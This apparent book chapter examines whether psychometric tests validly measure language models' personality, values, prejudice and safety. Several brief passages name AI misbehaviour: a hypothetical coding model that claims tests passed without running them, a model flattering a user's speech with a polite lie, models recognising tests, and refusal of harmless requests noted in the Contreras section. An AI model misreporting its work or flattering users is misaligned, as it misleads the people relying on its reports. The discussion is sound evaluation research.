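If half the questions for each trait are reverse-scored, a model that always gives the same answer will score 3 on all five traits, whichever answer it repeats. A model that always agrees, for example, will agree that it is both talkative and quiet, but get the same score as a person in the middle of the scale. Average scores in one human sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a researcher who looked only at the totals could conclude that the model has a normal personality.

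Sühr and colleagues object that a study like this could hardly have produced evidence against the idea that models have personalities. If the scores had been far from the human average, the researcher could have said that the model had an unusual personality. A better study would test a prediction that is likely to fail if the idea is wrong, for instance that a model that agrees it is talkative will deny being quiet.

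Early models often failed that test. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, compared three models with about a million people who had taken a 50-question test online. They measured how much each test-taker agreed with statements regardless of content, using an index on which always answering 4 gives a score of 2. People averaged close to zero, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. GPT-4 scored higher than 89 per cent of people, which is unusual but within the human range.

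A much larger study suggests that the problem extends beyond those models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models questionnaires and tasks about personality and risk. People who agree more with "I worry about things" usually agree less with "I keep my cool". For neuroticism, the correlation between average answers to these two kinds of question was −0.82 for people but +0.68 for models, so models that agreed more with one kind tended to agree more with the other. Five models gave the same answer to every question on the personality test.

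Meyer and colleagues use this correlation, r, to estimate how much of the variation between test-takers comes from a habit of answering towards one end of the scale:

share due to the answering habit = (1 + r) / 2

For neuroticism, this gives 9 per cent for people and 84 per cent for models. Across the five traits, the range was 9 to 16 per cent for people and 81 to 90 per cent for models. Some models leaned towards disagreeing, so a tendency to please doesn't fully explain the pattern. Having models choose between gambles instead of answering questions didn't help, since a model can favour the option labelled B as easily as "agree".

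These percentages describe differences between models, so they can make answering habits look stronger than they are. If training had made every model equally calm, the models would hardly differ in calmness, and even a weak answering habit would explain most of the remaining variation. Also, 46 of the 56 models were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The ten commercial models had weaker habits, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness they were no more biased than a typical person. Still, Meyer and colleagues found that even Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 got noticeably different profiles from the ordinary questions and the reversed ones.

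The answering habit also undermines a check psychologists rely on. Cronbach's alpha measures how well answers to the questions on a scale agree with one another, and a value above 0.7 usually counts as acceptable. The models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96 on scales with few or no reversed questions. But these high values came from the models giving similar answers to everything, and on balanced scales the agreement fell to about zero.

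### GPT-4 and the inventive person

Sühr and colleagues also compare factor loadings, which show how strongly an answer depends on a trait. One of their examples is a Big Five Inventory-2 statement about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, which is supposed to reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60. With standardised scores, squaring the loading gives the share of variation in answers that the trait explains, here 36 per cent.

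Sühr and colleagues then gave all 60 statements to a 2023 version of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) 100 times, with some randomness in its answers. They had to leave out 18 statements because GPT-4 gave the same answer to them every time. The statement's loading on open-mindedness was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's answers to it. The statement was almost as closely related to neuroticism, at 0.24. They conclude that this statement can't be used to measure a model's personality.

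The comparison sets 470 different people against one model answering 100 times, so it is less damaging than it looks. If a psychologist gave one woman the same questionnaire on 100 mornings, her answers would vary a little with her mood, but probably not in the pattern that separates inventive people from conventional ones. The factor loadings from her answers could look as odd as GPT-4's, and nobody would conclude that she had no personality. Sühr and colleagues admit that treating one model as a population is disputable. They did it because the alternative requires a representative sample of models, which nobody has defined.

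In the 2023 experiments, the researchers created variety by telling each model to answer as 100 different characters, including a vegan who did yoga and worked in marketing. The five human traits did not emerge clearly from those answers either. This comparison is fairer, but if the traits had emerged, the reason might only have been that the model was good at playing characters.

### What counts as a population of models

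Binet's norm group was tiny, but he drew it from a definite population, the schoolchildren of Paris. With language models, it isn't obvious what to count as a participant. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns against treating 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 participants, because doing so makes results look far more precise than they are.

Counting each model once is better, but many models are closely related because developers often train an existing base model a little further for some purpose. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) sorted 21 public models of the same design into six families, each descended from a single base model.

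Models that descend from the same base can create a pattern that looks like general intelligence. Suppose that 90 of 100 models descend from a base that is good at law and chemistry, and the other ten from a base that is bad at both. Scores in the two subjects will correlate almost perfectly, and a factor analysis will find a strong general factor. But the data contain only two independent test-takers, one of which happens to be better at both subjects.

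Researchers can remove some of the duplicates. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes how Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models on a public leaderboard to 591. A single factor still accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation in the remaining models' scores, compared with an average of 45.9 per cent in the human samples that Warne and Burningham collected. Kearns thinks that such factors, which resemble the g found in human test scores, often stand in for the size of the model, which researchers can look up for open models. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size explained about a quarter of the variation in the factor, so something else must matter too, perhaps the amount of training data.

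Kearns has two more reasons to doubt that models form a population in the usual sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in private tests, which would bias the sample. The models also change so quickly that norms soon go out of date. The Flynn effect makes human norms outdated too, but over decades. Even a well-chosen sample might not behave as one group. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that factor analysis assumes the same loadings for every test-taker, whereas models with different designs and training could differ in how their abilities are related.

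### A survey that most models passed

Some researchers are more optimistic. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a survey based on the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory that people adopt technology they find useful and easy to use. Its 13 statements cover Amazon's product recommendations and plans to buy from Amazon again. The survey was taken once by each of 248 online survey workers who had recently shopped there, and 500 times each by GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3. Because a model tends to repeat itself, each run began by showing it a random answer to a random question, and it then answered the rest.

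Li and colleagues checked the answers in four ways:

- **Agreement within a topic.** Answers to statements about the same thing should go together. They did for people and for three of the models, but LLaMA-2's alpha for plans to buy was only 0.41.
- **Separation between topics.** Statements about usefulness should go together more closely than they go with statements about ease of use. Every model passed.
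- **Prediction.** Usefulness and ease of use explained 59.9 per cent of the variation in people's plans to buy, 44.3 per cent in GPT-4o's and 18.4 per cent in GPT-3.5's.
- **Similarity to people.** In every group, both usefulness and ease of use went with stronger plans to buy, which Li and colleagues counted as a pass.

The last check was lenient, because it ignored how strong each effect was:

| Test-taker | Effect of usefulness on plans to buy | Effect of ease of use |
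|---|---|---|
| People | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

Ease of use mattered about three times as much as usefulness for people, while usefulness mattered more for all four models. A shop that surveyed models instead of customers would have focused on improving usefulness, which mattered less to its customers. Li and colleagues did not test for measurement invariance.

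All 13 statements are also favourable to Amazon or its recommendations, so a habit of agreeing would make the answers correlate. That can't be the whole explanation, since the models distinguished usefulness from ease of use. More likely, the random first answer suggested a certain kind of customer, and the model filled in the rest of that customer's opinions. This skill is close to what Li and colleagues wanted to study, which was whether models understand how people's attitudes fit together, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4o itself plans to buy anything.

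### A questionnaire written for models

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop borrowing human tests and develop tests for AI. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tried this with 300 questions about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, and Contreras weighted the answers so that each model counted once. Five qualities emerged: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Each had an alpha of at least 0.93, and all five appeared in both halves of the data.

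This questionnaire did well on the usual internal checks, but the models' answers were a poor guide to their behaviour. Contreras had the models respond to 20 ordinary requests and asked 151 people to rate a sample of the responses. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings averaged 0.09. It was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, though with so few models even that could be chance. For guardedness it was −0.14. Based on its own answers, Claude Opus 4.6 was far less guarded than average, but the human raters found it slightly more guarded than average.

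Twenty requests are a small sample of behaviour, but the raters were evidently detecting something real, because their ratings correlated at 0.51 with the AI judges' ratings. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions agreed better with the AI judges (0.53) than with people (0.18). A developer who validated the questionnaire using only AI judges might have thought that this part worked. Contreras showed that replacing human traits with traits chosen for models does not make a questionnaire valid, at least when the model describes itself.

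### Human tests as tasks

We can test whether a model can answer the questions in a law exam without a theory of machine personality. If we read the score only as a record of how well the model did that task, most of the objections about human traits no longer apply. Sühr and colleagues agree that comparing models with people on human tests can be informative, but they object to treating the score as evidence of a trait.

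A person who passes the bar exam has usually learned other things that lawyers need, such as not inventing court cases, so the examiners don't have to test for them, but a model may pass without having learned them. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom an American judge punished for citing cases that an AI system had made up. There is no sign that an exam score misled the lawyers, but the case illustrates a fault that a good score may not reveal.

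Benchmarks can also rank models without measuring a trait. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so extra training in law can raise a model's average a lot. That gain would be weak evidence of greater intelligence, but it is acceptable in a contest whose rules everyone knows. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that such contests have driven progress in machine learning, and that their rankings are often stable. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed the same.

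Sühr and colleagues accept this defence but argue that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. People and language models have learned from very different material, so a model that outscores people on one test may score below them on another that looks similar.

### Lessons from babies and animals

Like AI researchers, psychologists who study babies and animals can't assume that their subjects think like human adults. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a write-up of a 2025 lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell proposes that AI researchers borrow these psychologists' methods. She advises researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in other things, test rival explanations, and vary the test items. She also advises them to study how a system reaches its answers, consider whether something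 unrelated to the ability being tested is lowering its score, analyze its mistakes, and publish disappointing results.

The case of Clever Hans, a German horse, shows why it matters to consider rival explanations for correct answers. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof, and a committee found no trick in 1904. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst later found that the horse failed when the questioner did not know the answer, or when it could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping in response to tiny changes in the questioner's expression.

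Some disputes in research on babies have lasted longer. In 2007, researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another climb a hill over one that pushed it down. In 2012, others noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scene, and found that infants' choices depended on the bouncing. The first team responded with new experiments, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this kind of argument.

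One dispute over language models did go back and forth a few times. A 2023 study reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at letter puzzles. For example, if abc changes to abd, then pqrs should change to pqrt. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then gave GPT models the same kind of puzzle with a shuffled alphabet. If the alphabet starts a, b, e, d, c, the letter after b is e. People did about as well as before and the models did much worse, which suggested that the models' skill depended on the familiar alphabet.

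The researchers behind the 2023 study replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which those models did badly without running code. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, find this plausible. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet. Trouble with counting could explain the errors without any weakness at analogies, but anyone using the model on unfamiliar material would still have to expect them.

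Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model that fails a task must lack the ability the task is meant to test. In an earlier comparison, people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Without the examples, the models had been in roughly the same position as Jahoda's teenagers in Ghana before they practised.

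Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing a model's success because it did not solve the task as a person would. A model with a general method for adding can add, even if no human has ever used that method, whereas a model that has memorised a huge table of sums can't really add, because it will fail on a sum outside the table. One objection is that we must judge models by human thought because it is the only undisputed example we have. Millière and Rathkopf answer that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking, but shouldn't be a condition that every other mind has to meet.

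How a model solves one problem can still indicate whether it will solve the next. Mitchell's group gave o3 and two other models simple grid puzzles in which numbers stood for colours, and asked them to state the rule they had used. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Gemini's rule depended on the numerical properties of the colour codes. The rule fitted the examples, but Gemini's answer was wrong. The objection to such a rule is that it fails on a new grid, so the objection would not apply to a strange rule that kept working.

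## Testing the values of language models

A tester can check a model's rule by trying it on another grid, but can't check an answer about whether divorce is ever justifiable in the same way. Researchers who want to know a language model's values therefore mostly give it opinion surveys, moral questionnaires and tests of prejudice, and compare its answers with people's.

Method bias can affect the results because the layout of a question may sway a model's answer. Item bias can affect them because some questions make only certain models refuse, and construct bias can affect them because the people who judge a model may disagree about what "harm" or "honesty" means.

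### The same question, asked differently

The Political Compass Test presents 62 statements and places respondents on two scales, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Many researchers have given it to models. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that most of these researchers had forced the model to pick one of the test's answers. Models gave substantially different answers when they weren't forced, and their answers also changed with the method of forcing and with paraphrasing. The answers changed again when the models could reply freely, as they do to real users.

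*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the test anyway, citing evidence that models lean the same way politically across different questionnaires. Both findings can be true, because a model may score left of centre on every test but at a different position each time. The direction is therefore more reliable than the exact position.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared the effects of such changes with the differences between countries. People in 15 countries had answered 180 survey questions on a four-point scale. With all answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then answered the same questions, with the options listed in ascending or descending order and the answer given as either an option's number or its words.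 These changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, so reversing the order of the options could shift a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

Khan and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked for decisions instead of opinions. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the five models which version they preferred. Asking the models to explain themselves before answering significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

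Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others, based on choices between two options. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 11 countries in pairs, using two scales. It again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint it chose "no preference" every time.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking came more from the forced choice than from any settled preference. That may be right, but GPT-4o's neutral answers don't prove it. A manager may say that all applicants are equal and still pick the same kind of person whenever there is only one job. GPT-4o may likewise have learned that "no preference" is the proper answer about human lives. The forced choices could matter if someone used the model for a task that required ranking people, but only testing it on that task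 would show whether they do.

### How much of an answer is noise

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, propose a way to check whether a question can tell models apart at all. They gave 12 models ten questions that researchers use to place countries on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. One axis of the map runs from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. They repeated each question ten times with the same wording, and also tried 30 versions of the instructions, which differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question they calculated

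noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeats + spread over versions) / spread between models

Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point scale have a spread of 0.4 over repeats and 0.8 over versions, and the average answers of the 12 models have a spread of 1. The ratio of the first two spreads combined to the third is 1.2, so a single answer is poor evidence that this model differs from the others. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42 per cent. It was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A friendly or combative tone moved one small model by up to 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries, and another by only 0.11.

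A ratio can be high even when a model answers fairly consistently, because the denominator is the spread between models. If all 12 models agreed closely, even slight variation in one model's answers would give a high ratio. Nine of the 12 were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratio exceeded 1 on only one question, but Nguyen and Ahmad could not measure how much its answers varied over repeats, so they may have understated its ratios. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, it changed its number in 25 of 29 alternative versions of the question, but its answers mostly stayed close together, with a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

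Refusals are harder to deal with. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the one on national pride. Attitudes to abortion and homosexuality are among those that best distinguish countries on this map, so dropping those questions would change what the map measures.

Rewording a question can make it less reliable. AceGPT refused a question about how important God was, so Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" instead. The new wording made that question the least reliable of the ten, and its reliability improved when they went back to the original.

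### Whose answers a model resembles

Despite this noise, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map were on the self-expression side, where most rich Western countries are. This agrees with earlier comparisons between models and national surveys.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared an Anthropic model's answers to 2,556 questions from two international surveys with the answers of people in different countries. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave to each option with the share of people in each country who had chosen it. They scored the similarity from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical figures, and averaged each country's scores over all the questions. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some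 European and South American countries.

A close match overall can hide large differences on single questions. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans, 49 per cent of Turks and 83 per cent of Russians chose it. The model therefore differed widely from its supposed closest match as well as from the Russians.

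Durmus and colleagues also asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. Its answers became more like that country's overall, but sometimes relied on stereotypes. Asked to answer as a Russian would, the model gave a 74 per cent probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 0.5 per cent to the answer that it is acceptable. About 31 per cent of Russians had called it unacceptable and 42 per cent acceptable. Khan and colleagues later found that when models answered as people of a given nationality, their answers were further from human answers, on average, than different countries' answers were from one another. The distance was six times as large as that between countries with a standard prompt, and still nearly twice as large with a prompt optimised on half of the questions.

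*Which Humans?*, by Atari, Xue and colleagues, also found a Western lean. Models performed cognitive tasks most like people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and the less a society fit that description, the weaker the resemblance (a correlation of −0.70). The paper criticises researchers for calling models humanlike without saying which humans they mean. According to IT Brief Australia, the team later repeated the work with newer models and with survey questions in Spanish, and the results hardly changed.

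Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested whether these models lean towards American values because most of them came from American companies. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models a moral questionnaire with 36 statements and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce are justifiable. Before comparing the answers, they standardised each person's and each model's ratings so that a habit of giving high numbers to everything would not affect the comparison. The models from both countries answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese reduced the lean only slightly.

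Some of the models' lean towards Americans may come from the measure. On the moral questionnaire, even the average of the Chinese participants was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. This can happen if Americans mostly answer in a similar way, the Chinese average partly shares that pattern, and Chinese people differ more from one another. The models leaned further towards the Americans than the Chinese average did, so the measure does not explain the whole lean.

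### Why a match with the average can mislead

Averages hide differences within countries, as a comparison with individual Europeans shows. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model every question 20 times and used its most common answer. They then compared this with each person's answer:

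alignment = 1 − (distance between the two answers / number of options)

Swedes agreed with the models most and Bulgarians least, with a gap of about 0.09. Across the whole sample, richer, better educated and less religious people agreed with the models more. Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims. Differences between the countries' populations, such as income and education, did not explain the gaps between countries. But a person's country explained only 7 to 28 per cent of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. Adding 15 facts about the person, such as age, income and religion, still left more than half of the variation unexplained for every model. A model whose answers are close to the Swedish average may therefore differ greatly from the views of an individual Swedish user.

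A model can also score well by giving neutral answers. If equal numbers of people choose each answer on a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 has an average alignment of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for a model that always answers 5. In the European study, the two models with the highest scores, Claude Opus 4.7 (0.745) and Mistral Large (0.708), were also the two that tended to answer at the midpoint. Wightman and colleagues checked that people's tendency to choose extreme answers did not explain the main differences between groups, but ranking the models by these scores would partly reward cautious answers.

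Models do something similar when they answer as people from different countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that their answers for all countries bunched together near the middle of nearly every scale. Such answers will be close to the average for any country whose average is near the middle, even if the model has learned nothing about that country.

The human surveys may not be comparable across countries either. Wightman and colleagues cite a warning that value scales from the World Values Survey lack measurement invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. The distance between a model and Nigeria may therefore partly reflect how Nigerians read the question or use the scale. (Other researchers have found better evidence of invariance for a set of 21 questions in the European survey.)

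Even without these problems, a match would show only that the model gives similar answers. Someone holds a value if it guides their choices, and a survey doesn't record those choices. A match also wouldn't show that the model serves people well. To help a devout user plan a religious fast, a model needs to know the rules and respect the user's wish to follow them, whatever rating it gives the importance of God.

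What people want from AI is a separate question. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in parts of Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas about how AI should represent their cultures. They recommend involving communities in development, paying attention to religion and tradition as well as geography, and handling cultural "redlines" with care. A model could match a country's average answer to every question on a values survey and still cross one of these redlines.

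### What models say and what they do

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared six models' statements about values with the actions they chose in described situations. In one example about health in Nigeria, a model rejected the value of social power but agreed with an action that expressed it. The gaps between stated values and chosen actions were substantial and varied with the value, the culture and the topic. However, the models were picking actions from descriptions, which is still much like filling in a questionnaire.

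Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, used more realistic tasks. They gave three established psychological tests to 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each test, they chose a task that might reveal the same quality.

| Quality | Psychological test | Realistic task |
|---|---|---|
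| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for men and women |
| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods to white and black people moving to a city |
| Morality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Advise people who face moral dilemmas |

The sexism test covers both hostile views, such as the belief that women want control over men, and "benevolent" views of women as pure but in need of protection. The racism test covers beliefs such as the idea that black Americans would do as well as whites if they tried harder. The morality test measures how much someone values care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity.

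Jung and colleagues first checked whether the scores were reliable, meaning that a model answers consistently when nothing important has changed. They reworded the statements and compared the models with 150 Americans who answered both versions. Most models were as consistent as the people. Most also stayed largely consistent when the prompt ended with a question mark instead of a colon, keeping at least three quarters of their answers.

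Reversing the order of the options changed the models' answers much more, though it has little or no effect on people's. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism test, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28 per cent on the racism test. On a scale with five options, a model that answered at random would keep about 20 per cent.

Next, they checked whether scores on the different tests were related as they are in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). Models with more concern for authority tended to show more benevolent sexism (0.43), and those with more concern for fairness tended to show less hostile sexism (−0.37). Psychological theory predicts all three correlations. A psychologist might have concluded from these results alone that the tests worked. A habit of agreeing with everything could help produce the first two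 correlations, but not the third. All three figures are imprecise, though, because there were only 17 models, several of them closely related.

The tests failed to predict what the models did. For the reference letters, the researchers counted words that fit gender stereotypes and can affect hiring. For housing, they gave the models pairs of users who differed only in race, and measured whether white users got recommendations for better-off neighbourhoods. GPT-4o judged whether the moral advice upheld the value being tested. If the tests worked, models that scored higher for a quality should have shown more of it in the tasks. The correlations for the moral values were weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, so the models that looked least prejudiced on the tests tended to show the most prejudice in the tasks.

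Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but used many words such as "warm" and "generous" to describe female candidates. Larger models within a family tended to score lower on the racism test but to treat black and white users more unequally in housing. A company that relied on the questionnaires might have picked the wrong model for an estate agent.

Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or black people trigger behavior that models learned in safety training, whereas a request for a reference letter does not. The fixed answer scales may also contribute. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

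The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They rest on 16 models, because one could not follow the task instructions, and on one task for each quality. The tasks also depend on someone's standard of good behaviour. Calling a woman warm may hurt her chances of a managerial job but help her chances of a nursing job, and counting words does not distinguish the two cases. It is safer to conclude that the questionnaires did not predict these behaviours than that a low score is a bad sign. The scores are therefore useless for choosing a model unless someone shows that they predict behaviour elsewhere.

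### Behavioural tests and their judges

The natural response is to watch what models do instead of asking them about their values. Anthropic's Petri, a publicly available set of tools, automates this. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. One model, the auditor, acts it out with the model under test over many turns, and another model, the judge, scores the conversation. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models, using 111 descriptions that covered deception, flattery and other behaviour. It has since used Petri in assessing every new Claude model, starting with Sonnet 4.5. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 situations and, because models often recognise tests, made the scenes more realistic.

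A model can't pass these tests just by describing itself as honest. But the test designers still have to choose the 111 situations, as Binet had to choose his tasks, and decide what counts as bad behaviour. Designers who focus mostly on blackmail will learn little about how a model treats a user's elderly parents.

AI judges don't remove the need for a standard either. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found strong disagreements between models judging the same replies, even in English. In one category, Claude Haiku rated most replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields, while other judges were more lenient. A model could therefore look safer just because the tester picked a different judge.

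*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) limits this problem by using the judge only for comparisons. The judge scores traits such as evasiveness and refusal, and the researchers draw a conclusion only if one model's scores differ significantly from the others' under the same conditions. This works if the judge scores every model equally harshly. It can't show whether the models as a group are too evasive, and the comparison is misleading if the judge favors one model's style.

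*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) illustrates how many standards a behavioural test can contain. Jeripity Venkata asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts were in seven languages, and most presented the user as coming from one of ten countries. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with national survey answers on the same scale. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist, perhaps because the models relied on an old stereotype of the Japanese.

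The comparison depends on putting two different measures on one scale. For the arranged marriage, the local standard was how justifiable people in the country find divorce, but someone may accept divorce and still want parents to choose the spouse. A 3 from an AI judge also may not mean the same as a 3 calculated from a survey. If the judges gave high ratings too readily, all the advice would look too individualist. The two judges' ratings correlated at 0.575, which shows some agreement but leaves considerable room for subjective judgment.

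The differences between countries are more informative, since a judge's overall generosity would affect every country alike. Even so, the national average is a doubtful target. A woman in India who asks whether to keep her job after marriage is asking about her own decision, not about what most Indians think. She may be asking because she disagrees with the people around her, in which case advice that moved towards the average would suit them better than her.

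### Whether raters mean the same by "harm"

Most safety tests depend, directly or indirectly, on people who label examples as harmful or harmless. If those people come from one part of the world, their labels may be mistaken for a general standard. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 records and found only eight datasets that reported both where raters came from and other facts about them, such as age and gender.

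They grouped the raters' countries into cultural zones from the Inglehart-Welzel map. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped predict the ratings even after they accounted for age, gender and, where known, ethnicity. On average, adding the zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only about 5 per cent, so most disagreement was between people from the same zone.

A small average effect can still matter for particular examples. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quarters and looked for items that raters from exactly one quarter would probably call unsafe. These made up about 10 per cent of the items in most datasets. One was an angry post telling the Roman Catholic Church to "wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found it harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. Another was a post praising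 Uganda for fighting homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries called it harmful, compared with one of five from secular countries that put more weight on survival.

The figure of 10 per cent is rough. The study's formula can count an item as culturally sensitive if two of three raters from one group call it unsafe and none of three from another does. Raters who share a culture might also split that way by chance. Under a stricter threshold, the share fell to about 3 per cent. But no dataset balanced its raters by both culture and personal background, so the study may also have missed some sensitive items.

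*D3CODE* (2024) found that raters around the world disagreed most about items that mention particular social groups. Raters for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for South-East Asia, disagreed more about local cultural matters than about generic topics. The researchers settled the labels by majority vote, which produces a usable answer key but hides how many raters disagreed.

The ratings don't show whether people mean different things by "harm". Perhaps the raters who objected to the post about the Church count an insult to a religious institution as harm, while the others count only harm to people, which would be construct bias. But both groups might count such insults as harm and disagree about whether the post was insulting, or whether the Church deserved it.

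Some questions put to raters make it impossible to tell whether they agree for the same reason. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces a question about chatbot conversations that researchers put to Americans and Indians. It asks whether the last reply is unsafe "for any reason", including violence, bad advice, stereotypes and false claims. In the sample conversation, the chatbot tells someone who says they are fine that they don't have to talk to it. An American and an Indian might both answer yes, one because the reply seems cold to a person in distress and the other for a different reason, and their answers would be recorded as full agreement.

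Using AI models in place of foreign raters doesn't solve the problem. Saakyan and colleagues had four models predict the judgments of raters from each quarter of the map. On the dataset that covered all four quarters, none reliably did better than simply labeling everything unsafe. Models were more useful for picking out items that people from different places were likely to disagree about.

### Deception and the polite lie

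One reply is that the most important safety questions need much less cultural agreement. Suppose a coding model tells its user that all the tests passed, although it never ran them. Users in Lagos and Oslo may disagree about God, divorce and abortion, but both wanted to know whether the code worked. The model has failed them by their own standard, so the tester doesn't have to impose one. On the moral side, *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?* (2015) says people generally agree that it is bad to gain by lying at someone else's expense, though it offers this as common ground, not as a survey result.

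A polite lie is a harder case. A man shows a model the speech he has written for his daughter's wedding tomorrow and asks whether it is any good. The model would normally call such a speech dull, but it tells him the speech is lovely. Kant would have condemned this lie, but many people would think it kind. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) notes that people tell such lies for the sake of their relationships.

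The compliment could pass under Petri's deception category and fail under its sycophancy category. Anthropic describes deception as giving false information to achieve an objective or avoid detection, and it isn't clear that comforting a nervous father qualifies. Sycophancy means putting agreement with the user before accuracy, and the compliment is a plain example.

Testers can settle part of the question without agreeing about the ethics of kindness. They can give the model the same speech many times, sometimes as the user's work and sometimes as a stranger's. If the model calls the speech dull when a stranger is said to have written it and lovely when the user is, its praise depends on the supposed author. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong and someone who thinks white lies can be kind could both accept that finding and still disagree about whether the model had done wrong. Calling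 a model "honest", like calling it "intelligent", both describes and judges it, and the experiment can only help testers decide whether the description is accurate.

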